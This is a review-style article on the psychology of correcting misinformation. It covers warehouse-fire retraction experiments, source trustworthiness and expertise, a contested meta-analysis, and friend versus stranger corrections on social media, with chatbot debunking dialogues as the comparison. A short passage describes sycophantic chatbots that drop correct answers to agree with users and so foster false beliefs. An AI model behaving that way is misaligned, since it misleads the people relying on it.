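# Why Corrections From AI Systems Can Succeed Where Human Corrections Fail

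## What a correction has to overcome

A correction is any message meant to lower belief in a false claim, whether it comes from a newspaper that got a story wrong or a cousin replying to a post. Psychologists have studied how people respond to corrections since the 1970s, and they usually find that people believe the claim somewhat less but still use it when they reason. More recently, researchers have tested debunking dialogues, conversations in which a chatbot uses evidence to argue against a belief the person has described. These dialogues have lowered belief even in conspiracy theories. A chatbot is a different speaker from a cousin, and its message is usually longer and contains more evidence. Separating the effects of these two differences requires some knowledge of why corrections are hard.

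### The warehouse fire

In the classic demonstration, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 61 undergraduates a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Early on, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet started the fire, and a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The next messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain well. In message 11, the investigator reports that the closet was empty before the fire. A comparison group instead read at that point that two injured firefighters had left hospital, so they received no correction about the paint and gas.

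After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions that called for inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who did not know which booklet each student had read counted the answers that relied on the closet's supposed contents. Uncorrected readers gave 3.88 such answers on average and corrected readers gave 3.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. Although 80 per cent of the corrected readers recalled the correction that the closet was empty, as a group they still used the gas cylinders to explain the explosions.

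Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which a corrected claim tends to keep shaping a person's reasoning. The investigator's second message was a retraction, a correction that says only that a claim is false or withdrawn and gives little or no evidence.

A third group tested whether simply having paint and gas on their minds could explain the students' answers. In this group's booklet, the closet was empty from the start, and the paint and gas were stock in a shop across the street. Most of them remembered the shop's stock, but they averaged only 1.13 answers of the relevant kind. The claim lingered when it explained the fire, and mere mention was not enough. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, then tested whether readers draw conclusions before the correction arrives and never revise them. If so, an immediate correction should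 work better than a late one, but it did not.

The effect is less reliable when the withdrawn information is not part of a causal explanation. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether a withdrawn allegation continues to affect readers' impressions of the accused. One suggested reason is that such experiments often present a list of unrelated behaviours, with no event for the allegation to explain.

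### Why a retracted claim stays in use

One explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in the mental picture a reader has built of the event, which psychologists call a situation model. Paint and gas connect the details of the fire, so without them a reader who has to explain the explosions has no other cause to give. If that is right, a replacement cause should help. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 more students, some of whom read immediately after the retraction that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums. The table gives the average number of answers that fitted each cause.

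| What the group read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, a retraction, then signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The retraction alone had almost no effect. Adding the arson evidence brought the paint-and-gas answers most of the way down toward 2.10, the level among students who had never read about paint or gas. That level is above zero partly because the coder also counted general remarks about carelessness. But even with arson as another explanation, students mentioned the paint and gas directly about as often as the uncorrected group did.

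The other main explanation is that people keep both the claim and its retraction in memory, but recall the claim more easily. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews one version of this idea, in which a retraction attaches a kind of "false" tag to the claim. A familiar cue brings back the claim automatically, while recalling the tag takes effort. For example, someone might remember hearing that a food additive is dangerous but forget the later article withdrawing the story. The review cites supporting findings that the effect grows when people have met the claim repeatedly, when more time has passed and when the participants are older.

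The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that detail helps, because a detailed correction can fill the gap and also gives a person more to remember it by. Choosing between them is harder. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read a report that blamed a pharmaceutical company for killing fish in a river and later withdrew the accusation. The researchers paused the story after the accusation and again after the retraction to ask open questions about what had happened and why. The more the accusation persisted in people's answers after the retraction, the more strongly they agreed with it after a 45-minute delay (a correlation of 0.57).

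The experimenters also varied when readers learned how reliable each source was. Readers took reliability into account if they learned it before a statement, but not if they learned it after absorbing the statement, even though they had the information well before the final test. If the whole problem lay in retrieval, late information should have made some difference. So the result favours the idea that readers did not fully revise their picture of events, at least for this one story.

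An earlier result supports the opposite conclusion. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) reused the fire materials online and added a group who never read the original claim. This group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas was empty. Because they had no earlier explanation involving paint and gas, the correction should not have left a gap. Yet they referred to paint and gas about as often as people who had read both the claim and its retraction. That looks more like people remembering details without their context.

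The same work also gives reason for caution about replacement causes. When participants typed their own answers, the results were inconclusive about whether offering arson as the replacement cause worked better than a plain retraction. When participants divided points among fixed options, arson seemed to help, but the two statistical methods gave conflicting results on whether the difference was real. Each group had only 20 to 33 people. Ecker and colleagues, looking across many more experiments, still recommend a factual account with an alternative explanation as the most important element of a correction. It is fairly clear that a replacement cause helps, but uncertain how much.

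Restating the false claim while correcting it can also help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study that tracked readers' eye movements, found that an explicit reminder of the original claim weakened its later influence, presumably because readers could see what had changed. Unlike a one-line retraction, a long conversation has room for a reminder, the evidence and an alternative causal explanation.

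### The speaker, and how it feels to be wrong

The obstacles described so far don't depend much on who makes the correction. Source credibility is how far people believe a speaker, and it consists of perceived trustworthiness (honesty) and perceived expertise (knowledge). A speaker can easily have one without the other. A mechanic who says a car needs a new gearbox has the expertise but stands to earn from the repair, while a friend who says the car sounds fine is honest but may know nothing about gearboxes. Ecker and colleagues suggest that trustworthiness may matter more than expertise in factual corrections, with health and science as possible exceptions. Experiments that vary who retracts a claim address this question directly.

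Besides doubts about the speaker's credibility, a correction has to overcome the threat it poses to the listener's face, roughly in the sense of "losing face". The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson distinguished two sides of face, which *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024) summarises as the wish to have one's wants appreciated and the wish to act unimpeded. Someone who is corrected risks looking foolish or being pushed around. If a nephew announces in the family group chat that the miracle cure his aunt forwarded is a hoax, she looks gullible in front of her relatives and has someone half her age telling her what to post. In *Facing Falsehoods*, Malhotra and Pearce (2022) interviewed 26 young Indian adults about this kind of situation on WhatsApp and found that norms of politeness towards older relatives recurred in their accounts.

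A chatbot may avoid the problem, since it has no place in the family and a private chat has no audience. But people do carry social habits over to machines. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites research in which speakers used face-saving politeness even with robots, which have no face to save. That politeness doesn't necessarily mean people feel embarrassed in front of a robot.

Reactance is resistance to a message because it feels like pressure. A teenager who was about to put on a coat leaves it on the hook when a parent orders her to wear it. She objects to the order; she doesn't doubt the forecast or feel foolish. Machines can provoke reactance too. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), people rated direct feedback from a chatbot as more threatening to their freedom and less persuasive than polite feedback.

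The machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are neutral, accurate and without motives, could work in a chatbot's favour. Someone who checks a waiter's arithmetic but accepts the total at a self-checkout is relying on it. People differ in how strongly they hold this assumption, and *Machine heuristic* (2024) offers a seven-item scale for measuring it. The descriptions of machines associated with it include "expert" and "fair", but also unfavourable ones such as "rigid" and "superfluous".

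The heuristic is risky when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, when a user insists that a correct sum is wrong, the chatbot may apologise and adopt the user's figure. Anyone who thinks of the chatbot as a neutral calculator will take that agreement as independent confirmation.

The result can be an AI-fostered belief, which is a false belief that a chatbot introduced or strengthened by agreeing with it. For example, a traveller's passport might expire in two months when the destination country requires six months' validity. A chatbot that says the passport is fine introduces a false belief, or strengthens it if the traveller already thought so. The remedy might be a self-correction, in which the same chatbot takes back what it said, or an outside correction, such as a notice on the embassy's website.

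### Reading the results

The fire experiments counted inferences. In many later experiments, including those with chatbots, people rate their confidence that a claim is true on a scale from 0 to 100. A belief point is one step on that scale. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in a conspiracy theory that a chatbot had just promoted.

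Reports often give a percentage as well as a change in points, and the two are easy to confuse. If a person's confidence falls from 80 to 64, it drops by 16 points, or 20 per cent of its starting level. The person is still above the midpoint and still leans towards the claim. The same 16-point drop from 40 would be 40 per cent, so a percentage means little without the starting level. A mean fall of 16 points also doesn't show how many people changed their views. Everyone could have dropped by 16, or one person in five could have dropped from 80 to zero while the rest stayed the same.

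A control group goes through the same procedure without the correction, perhaps chatting with the bot about an unrelated subject. People who rate a belief twice often give slightly different answers anyway. If the control group's rating falls from 80 to 77 while the corrected group's falls from 80 to 64, the correction accounts for a drop of 13 points rather than 16.

To compare results measured on different scales, researchers usually use the standardised effect size, d. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Polite But Boring?*, the average rating of threat to freedom was 2.75 for direct feedback and 2.00 for polite feedback, a d of 0.77. A 16-point fall in belief gives a d of 0.8 if the standard deviation is 20, but only 0.5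 if it is 32.

A follow-up repeats the measurement days or months later. If the person who fell from 80 to 64 is back at 68 after two months, 12 of the 16 points have lasted. According to Ecker and colleagues, the benefits of a correction can last several weeks but sometimes fade sooner.

Confidence ratings can also miss some of a claim's influence, because a person may sincerely give the claim a low rating and still reason from it. In the fire experiments, when Johnson and Seifert asked their first 61 students directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1 per cent named the paint and gas. Yet 64.5 per cent had referred to those materials at least once in their answers without disputing them.

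A correction "succeeds" if it lowers belief by a meaningful amount compared with a control group, and "fails" if the change is negligible. A drop from 80 to 64 counts as a success even though the person still largely holds the belief, while a drop from 80 to 79 does not. Failed corrections do not usually backfire, which would mean strengthening the belief. An influential 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler raised that fear, but *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites later work with thousands of participants in which backfire was rare and corrections generally moved people towards the facts. Many human corrections also succeed by this standard, so the comparison with AI is about how far belief moves and how long the change lasts.

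## Retractions from trusted and distrusted sources

The most pessimistic estimate of how well human corrections work comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, which covered false claims on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They first reported an average effect of d = 0.19. After fixing some coding mistakes, they estimated d = 0.11 from 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, which includes zero. They concluded in the abstract that attempts to debunk such misinformation "were, on average, not successful". If that is right, a chatbot's corrections could have a small effect and still work better than human ones.

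### What the average contains

The figure of 0.11 combines two measurements. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explains them with an imaginary study in which people read fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID and then learn that it is false. Their average belief starts at 20 points, rises to 60 after the fake evidence and falls to 40 after the correction. The correction effect is the 20-point fall from 60 to 40. The persistence effect is the 20-point difference between the final belief and the starting belief. Chan and Albarracin put a minus sign on the persistence effects, pooled them with the correction effects and called the result the debunking effect. In the ant study, +20 and −20 average to zero, although the correction undid half of the increase in belief. Simmons compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter has lost with the five he still wants to lose and concluding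 that the diet did nothing.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, blamed the null result on this pooling and reran the original analysis code with the two effects separated. Simmons, who also separated them, got d = 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) reports a correction effect of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). This is lower than Simmons's estimate because the two analyses make different assumptions about effects from the same study.

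Chan and Albarracin nevertheless defended the pooling. They take "debunking" to mean falsifying a misconception, not just weakening it, so any leftover belief should count against a correction. Pooling also let them use every experiment, since only 28 per cent measured both effects. Their preregistered aim was to learn which conditions help or hinder corrections, and the overall average matters less for that.

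Chan and Albarracin also argued that pooling dealt with publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. The correction effects and the persistence effects each had a gap where the weakest results should have been. Because the gaps were on opposite sides, the pooled data looked more symmetrical, which they took as a sign of a more valid estimate. But opposite gaps can make data look symmetrical while both sets of studies are still missing, so the symmetry is weak evidence. The gap among the correction effects matters more, because it means that even 0.39 may be too high.

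Other analyses also suggest that the null result is fragile. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results but found the pooled effect became statistically significant under different meta-analytic methods. *The effectiveness of refutation text*, a meta-analysis of 71 articles, compared texts that refute a scientific misconception with texts that don't, and found a consistent advantage for refutation.

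People lower their belief after a correction, but not all the way back to where it started. Both sides of the dispute accept this, and Chan and Albarracin write that they "never suggested that corrections had no effect". An effect of 0.39 is between small and medium, and would be about ten points on a 0 to 100 belief scale with a standard deviation of 25. The 2023 meta-analysis found that human corrections of scientific misinformation work better when they are detailed and worse when the subject is politically polarised.

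### Honesty, knowledge and a stake in the answer

An average over 75 studies shows little about whether it matters who makes a correction. Guillory and Geraci (2013) varied the source directly in *Correcting erroneous inferences in memory*. Their participants read a report that someone had seen a politician accept a bribe, and later read a retraction. In the first experiment, participants referred to the bribe less often in their answers when the retraction came from a highly credible source than from one with little credibility.

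In their next two experiments, Guillory and Geraci tested expertise and trustworthiness separately. Varying the source's expertise while keeping trustworthiness moderate made no difference to how well retractions worked. When they varied trustworthiness and kept expertise moderate, the more trustworthy sources produced more effective retractions. An experiment they published in 2010 suggests why trustworthiness might matter so much. When asked why someone had issued a retraction, most people thought it corrected an earlier mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up and relied more on the original claim.

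Expertise made no difference, which is odd because experts usually persuade people better than non-experts do. The choice of sources may explain this. Two of the three expert sources were the accused politician and his campaign manager, while one of the inexpert sources was the wife of his political rival. A campaign manager knows a lot about politics, but that doesn't help much in establishing whether money changed hands in a particular room, and he has an obvious reason to deny it.

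Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, repeated the test but separated expertise from trustworthiness more clearly. They wrote short news stories, each containing a claim that someone later retracts. In one, a report blames fish deaths in a river on pollution from a nearby mine, until a named speaker explains that mining caused no contamination. A pilot group rated possible speakers, such as a water department biologist or a mine employee, on both qualities.

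In the main experiment, 53 students each read one story in every condition and, after a ten-minute distraction, answered questions about what had happened and who was responsible. The researchers scored each set of answers from 0 to 10 for how much the student still relied on the original claim. A second experiment, with 68 other students, had fewer kinds of speaker but added a condition in which the claim never appeared. The table gives the average scores.

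| Who withdrew the claim | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.31 | 4.93 |
| Distrusted, not an expert | 5.04 | not tested |
| Distrusted expert | 5.19 | 5.88 |
| More trusted, not an expert | 4.37 | not tested |
| More trusted expert | 4.33 | not tested |
| Highest on both qualities | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| The claim never appeared | not tested | 3.13 |

In the first experiment, how well a retraction worked depended on the source's trustworthiness, not its expertise. When a distrusted source retracted the claim, students relied on the claim about as much as when nobody retracted it, even if the source was an expert. Retractions from the more trusted sources lowered the reliance score by about one point. These sources were only near the middle of the trust scale, yet the sources that students rated highest on both trustworthiness and expertise did no better. This hints that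 avoiding distrust matters more than earning a lot of trust, although a sample of 53 students is too small to settle the question.

In the second experiment, none of the retractions worked. Students who read a retraction from a distrusted expert relied on the claim slightly more than those who read no retraction, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Ecker and Antonio suspect their procedure was the cause, because this time students had to rate the credibility of every message as they read it, which may have made them suspicious of the retractions in particular. The retractions also denied the claim without giving any supporting argument.

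Ecker and Antonio treat this as a failure to replicate the effect of trustworthiness. But both experiments compared the distrusted expert with the source highest on both qualities, and the gap was 0.64 points each time. In the second experiment the gap was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. Still, the results differ more on whether a bare retraction has any effect than on whether trust makes a difference.

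Believing the retraction was not enough, either. In the second experiment, the 23 students who gave the trustworthy source's retraction the highest possible credibility rating still averaged 4.83, well above the 3.13 for stories in which the claim never appeared.

In *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, Susmann and Wegener (2022) thought that expertise had failed in the earlier experiments because so many of the experts had something to gain. They gave 226 online participants a version of the warehouse fire in which a police investigator, John Anderson, withdraws the claim about paint and gas. Some read that Anderson had over 20 years on the force and had investigated hundreds of fires, while others read that he had less than a year and had never investigated one. Half of each group also learned that he owned a large amount of stock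 in the paper company, and that the stock would lose much of its value if the materials had been in the room.

When Anderson owned no stock, people believed him more if he was a veteran than if he was a novice, and the veteran's retraction left them with less belief in the paint and gas. This held after the researchers controlled for how trustworthy he seemed. When he owned stock, his experience no longer helped. A second study of 353 people varied trustworthiness as well as expertise and found similar effects.

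The disagreement with earlier work may come partly from the choice of measure. Guillory and Geraci counted inferences, while Susmann and Wegener also asked people outright whether they believed the claim, and note that answers to the two kinds of question are only moderately correlated. A speaker's expertise could easily affect what people say they believe more than how they explain an explosion.

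A correction's framing can also suggest whether the speaker has a side. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a preregistered experiment, found that corrections worked better when framed as fact-checks than as scientific disagreements. Perhaps readers assume that a fact-checker has looked into the matter, whereas a scientist in a dispute has a position to defend.

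Evidence on whether the speaker matters is mixed. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones, possibly because readers paid little attention to either quality. Ecker and Antonio cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky in which the credibility of the original source strongly affected continued influence, but the credibility of the retracting source had no significant effect. The river experiment by Hey and colleagues, which was much larger than Ecker and Antonio's, found effects of both. When readers knew in advance whether the speaker was a reputable journalist or a less credible blogger, both the accusation and the retraction were more influential coming from a journalist.

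The speaker probably matters, but the effects are modest and easily disappear. Distrust can make a retraction useless, and expertise helps most when the speaker has no stake in the answer. The machine heuristic could therefore help a chatbot, since people who see no motive have less reason to discount its expertise.

### When keeping the belief is reasonable

Someone who shrugs off a campaign manager's denial may be reasoning well. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that psychologists have been too quick to treat continued influence as a bias. A reader who meets a claim and then a retraction has two conflicting statements, and has to judge how reliable each speaker is. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a retraction should change the reader's mind. In a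 simplified form it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(retraction if claim true) / P(retraction if claim false)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who is 80 per cent sure that the politician took a bribe has prior odds of 80 to 20, or 4. The fraction is the probability that this speaker would deny the bribe if it had happened, divided by the probability that the speaker would deny it if it hadn't.

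Suppose an independent investigator would deny the bribe 10 per cent of the time if it were real and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Multiplying the reader's odds of 4 by 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, reduces them to 0.44. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.44/1.44, so the reader's belief should fall from 80 to about 31 per cent.

The campaign manager would deny the bribe 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. The fraction is therefore about 0.89, so the odds fall only to 3.56 and the reader's belief drops two points, to about 78 per cent. This small change is right, because the manager would probably have denied the bribe either way.

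A retraction from someone honest but uninformed should carry no more weight. A neighbour with no idea what happened might sincerely doubt the story, but if she would be equally likely to doubt it whether or not it was true, the fraction is 1 and belief should stay at 80 per cent. A retraction should change belief only if the speaker can tell whether the claim is true and would say so honestly. This fits Susmann and Wegener's finding that readers gave weight to Anderson's experience until they learned about his stock.

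Evidence can help a retraction persuade people who distrust its source. Suppose the campaign manager produces television footage of the politician in another city at the time of the alleged bribe, and that he would have a 2 per cent chance of producing such footage if the politician were guilty and a 40 per cent chance if the politician were innocent. The odds of guilt then fall from 4 to 0.2, and belief in guilt drops to about 17 per cent, although the manager is no more honest than before. Ecker and Antonio's readers had only a denial and a job title to go on. A debunking dialogue offers much more, so it could in principle persuade someone who doesn't particularly trust the chatbot.

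The full model treats each speaker's reliability as uncertain and allows the second statement to depend on the first. A newspaper reporter, for instance, usually knows what a colleague has already written. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019) tested the model with 101 people who read four short news reports. In one, a police officer gave a cause for an accident. In the retraction groups, either the original speaker or a different one then withdrew the claim.

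The participants rated how reliable they expected the speakers to be, and how likely a reliable or unreliable speaker would be to make an error. The researchers put the average ratings into the model to calculate what a person with those assumptions should conclude. After a retraction, the predicted belief in the claim stayed above its starting level and the speakers' estimated reliability fell, so some continued influence was rational by the participants' own assumptions.

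The participants did not quite follow the model, however. They showed the usual continued influence effect when they judged statements about the events. But when they directly estimated the probability that the claim was true, their answers were lower than the model recommended, and even below the starting level, so on that measure they gave the retraction too much weight. Desai and colleagues add that although many individuals accepted the model's assumptions, very few could carry out the complicated revision it requires. The average answers may look more rational than the reasoning that produced them.

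Other results are difficult to explain as rational caution. A consistent Bayesian would use information about a speaker's reliability whenever it arrived, but Hey and colleagues' readers ignored it when it came late. Ecker and Antonio's 23 students kept reasoning from a claim even after rating its retraction fully credible. Distrust can explain why a campaign manager's denial fails, but it is much less useful for explaining why people believe a retraction and then neglect to use it. For that, the older explanations, an unrevised picture of events or a failure of memory, seem more plausible.

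### The cost to the original source

Westbrook, Wegener and Susmann (2023) found in *Mechanisms in continued influence* that a correction also lowers trust in the source it corrects. In Madsen and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the first speaker as more reliable at the end than at the beginning if nobody contradicted that speaker. After a retraction, they rated the first speaker as less reliable, whether that speaker or someone else withdrew the claim.

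The model predicted that when two speakers disagreed, the second would lose more credibility than the first. Participants instead trusted the two about equally afterward. Some loss of trust in the first speaker helps an outside correction, since a claim from a less reliable source deserves less belief.

Speakers who correct themselves, including chatbots, are in a more awkward position. A newspaper that admits it got a story wrong is asking readers to trust the admission just after giving them a reason to doubt the newspaper. But the admission is embarrassing, and a newspaper would rarely withdraw a true story, so under the formula the retraction is strong evidence. Madsen and colleagues found continued influence whether speakers withdrew their own claims or someone else did.

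## Corrections from friends, family and strangers

The speakers in the retraction experiments were mostly strangers with job titles, such as a police investigator or a campaign manager. In everyday life, the person who objects to a false claim is often a friend, a cousin or a stranger on social media. A friend usually has the honesty that made retractions more effective in several of those experiments, but may know no more about the subject than the person who got it wrong, and risks a quarrel by speaking up.

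### Who gets a reply on Twitter

Some people on Twitter (now X) answer a dubious post with a link to a fact-checking website. *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That* (Hannak, Margolin and colleagues, 2014) examined about 1,600 such replies from 2012 and 2013. Of these, 773 came from strangers (neither user followed the other) and 442 came from friends (each followed the other).

Most of these corrections got no answer. When the two users had not been talking in the previous ten minutes, 12.0 per cent of people responded to a friend's correction within ten minutes, compared with 4.2 per cent for a stranger's. When they had been talking, 57 or 58 per cent responded, whether the correction came from a friend or a stranger. The conversation itself may not be the cause, because people in the middle of one have already shown that they will answer that person. Still, a debunking dialogue always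 takes place inside a conversation, where strangers got responses about as often as friends.

Friends got more answers than strangers did, and their gentler approach might not be the only reason. Coders judged that 66 per cent of the friends' links challenged something the other person had said, compared with 85 per cent of the strangers' links. But even when the link was a challenge, 45 per cent of people answered a friend within ten minutes, compared with 27 per cent who answered a stranger. The coders had looked only at people who responded within a day, so the ten-minute figures show how quickly people answered more than how many did.

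In *Political Fact-Checking on Twitter*, Margolin, Hannak and Weber (2018) examined whether people accepted corrections, since a reply may also be an insult. They found 229 cases between January 2012 and April 2014 in which someone who had shared a falsehood replied to the person correcting it. People accepted 73 per cent of the corrections from friends and 39 per cent of those from strangers (Poynter, 2017). They were less willing to accept corrections of political rumours, but were still more likely to accept them from someone they were connected to, according to Cornell University's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news*.

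Margolin's explanation in the Cornell release is that "people don't want to look foolish in front of their friends". If so, fear of embarrassment can sometimes help a correction succeed. Someone who has passed on a hoax may decide that they will lose less respect by admitting the mistake than by defending the hoax.

The 34-point gap probably overstates the effect of friendship. The sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent, and someone who concedes in public may still privately believe the claim. Friends and strangers also correct people in different circumstances. When Hannak and colleagues mapped who followed whom, they found that strangers' fact-checks ran mostly between a liberal cluster and a conservative one, often to score points. A friend who posts a link is more likely to be trying to help.

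Random assignment can remove such differences. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) used bots that looked like human users to correct people who had shared one of 11 false political articles. The bots delivered 1,456 corrections, each with a link to the fact-checking site Snopes. The researchers chose at random whether the bot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it followed the user and liked three of their tweets the day before correcting them.

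Among the 745 users who received a correction from a bot of their own party, this friendly gesture raised engagement by 6.6 percentage points. Engagement included replying, liking or sharing the correction, and deleting the false post. Negative responses, in which people resisted the correction, rose by 5.2 points. Positive responses rose by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant either. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the gesture made people more likely to agree with the correction.

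A follow-up survey experiment with 1,606 people suggests why. Participants felt more obliged to answer someone who followed them, even when the message didn't correct anything. A follow and three likes form a much weaker tie than a friendship, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Margolin's gap comes from years of knowing someone.

Public corrections from strangers can even do slight harm. In an earlier experiment with similar bots, which SciTechDaily described, the news sources that users retweeted became about 1 per cent less accurate in the 24 hours after a correction.

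### Does closeness make a correction more convincing?

WhatsApp chats are private and encrypted, so researchers cannot easily send corrections and observe the results. Instead, they usually ask people to imagine who sent the correction. Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues did this with mobile internet users in India and Pakistan in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2022). Their earlier project report, *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), gives samples of 1,799 and 2,003 people, about half of whom passed the attention checks. It also describes a similar experiment in Nigeria.

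Depending on their group, participants gave the first name of a close friend or relative, or of a casual acquaintance, who either shared their politics or did not. They then read a false story that suited their political side, rated it, and saw a correction as text, an image or a voice message. They had to imagine that the person they had named had sent it.

People were more willing to pass on a correction from a close friend or relative than one from an acquaintance. They also preferred corrections from people who shared their politics, and the two preferences added together. The p-values for closeness were below one in a million in both countries, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the difference was not necessarily large. The clearest results came from participants' own descriptions of how close they were to the sender. When the researchers compared the randomly assigned groups,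 they found an effect of closeness only among people who had passed the attention checks.

People were more likely to share a correction from someone close to them, such as a sister, than from an acquaintance, but only if they already thought it was accurate. The reported differences in belief were between message formats. In India, voice messages reduced belief in the false story more than text or images did (p = 0.007). In Pakistan, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The researchers suggest that a voice may feel more personal, or that people are used to receiving voice messages on these apps.

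*The Story My Friend Told Me* (Wang and Kashian, 2024) looked more directly at belief. In an online experiment, participants read a correction of misinformation about nicotine replacement therapy, the patches and gums that help people stop smoking. The correction was written either as a story or as ordinary information, and participants imagined that a close or distant friend had endorsed it. The researchers measured beliefs and attitudes immediately and again a week later.

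When the endorser was a close friend, the story made them seem more trustworthy than the plain version did, and that trust was associated with more favourable beliefs and attitudes at both times. With a distant friend, this indirect effect was not statistically significant. The result depends on both the speaker and the format, so it doesn't show that close friends persuade better whatever they say. The link from trust to belief is also less certain than the story's effect on trust, because the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it.

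### Short corrections from other users

Friends rarely write a careful argument. They more often reply with something like *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, which Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024) used as the title of their paper on an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India. The experiment tested whether such brief corrections work. *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?* (Chowdhury, 2020) describes the design of an early version, in which participants read nine chat threads. In the control condition, a second user only thanked the person who had posted the rumour. In other conditions, the second user expressed doubt without giving a reason, or cited a source.

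Badrinathan and Chauchard found that the corrections substantially reduced belief in rumours, even those tied to strong group identities. Whether a rumour was corrected at all mattered more than how sophisticated the correction was, and citing a source made corrections more effective in only a minority of cases.

Badrinathan also co-wrote a study with a less encouraging result, *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, to 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. One group saw the posts without corrections. A second saw a short correction from another user under four of the false posts, and a third saw the same kind of correction with a preview of a news organisation's fact-check. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim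 from 0 to 3. The table shows how ratings in the second and third groups differed from those in the first.

| Country | Correction without a link | Correction with a link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Only the Indian result with a link was statistically significant. Converted to a 0 to 100 scale, it is a little over 5 belief points, while the Indian result without a link is fewer than 3. British participants hardly believed the false claims to begin with, so they had little room to change. Across the three countries, adding a link lowered accuracy ratings by only another 0.05, which could be due to chance.

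It is hard to say why short corrections worked so much better in the earlier Indian experiment. That experiment used chat threads, while the later one used Facebook posts about a pandemic that had dominated the news for a year, and people may simply have believed one set of rumours more strongly than the other. The two experiments did, however, have similar results on the value of a source.

That result seems to count against the idea that evidence makes a correction work. Altay and colleagues also cite research in which the World Health Organization and anonymous Facebook users corrected people about equally well, so a prestigious name did not add much either. But the participants could see only the headline of the linked fact-check. They could not click through to its argument, and nobody answered their objections. These experiments test whether a citation helps, so they don't show what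 a full explanation would do.

### Why relatives say nothing

Participants in these experiments always received a correction if the researchers assigned one, but people in real group chats might go a long time without one. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) found that attempts to correct misinformation were extremely rare, although fact-checkers had already debunked much of what was circulating. *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp*, which used two large collections of public and private group chats, also found few corrections. Members usually phrased them as polite requests. The people they corrected often ignored them or showed no interest in fixing the error, and some took offence at being corrected in front of the group.

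*What Explains the Spread of Misinformation in Online Personal Messaging Networks?* (2024) helps to explain the silence. It reports interviews with 102 members of the British public, among whom avoiding conflict was a particularly powerful norm. A woman who sees her father-in-law recommend a bogus cure has to weigh the benefit of correcting him against the risk of a long family argument. If she says nothing, she avoids the argument and can hope that nobody tries the cure.

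Close ties also make a claim harder to question. Chadwick's *New Study* describes small groups in which people trust information because of their bond with whoever shared it, whether or not anyone can check it. Questioning the information can then feel like questioning the relative who sent it. Some groups adopt rules about what members may post, which presumably makes an objection less personal.

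Pasquetto and colleagues heard similar worries in their 60 interviews in Nigeria and India. Most participants said they would correct only close friends, because correcting anyone else would be uncomfortable and not their place. Nigerian participants said their culture discouraged correcting older people or those of higher status, much as the young Indians in Malhotra and Pearce's interviews felt they had to be polite to their elders. One participant expected to look naive, believing that people who share false stories have an agenda and already know what they are doing.

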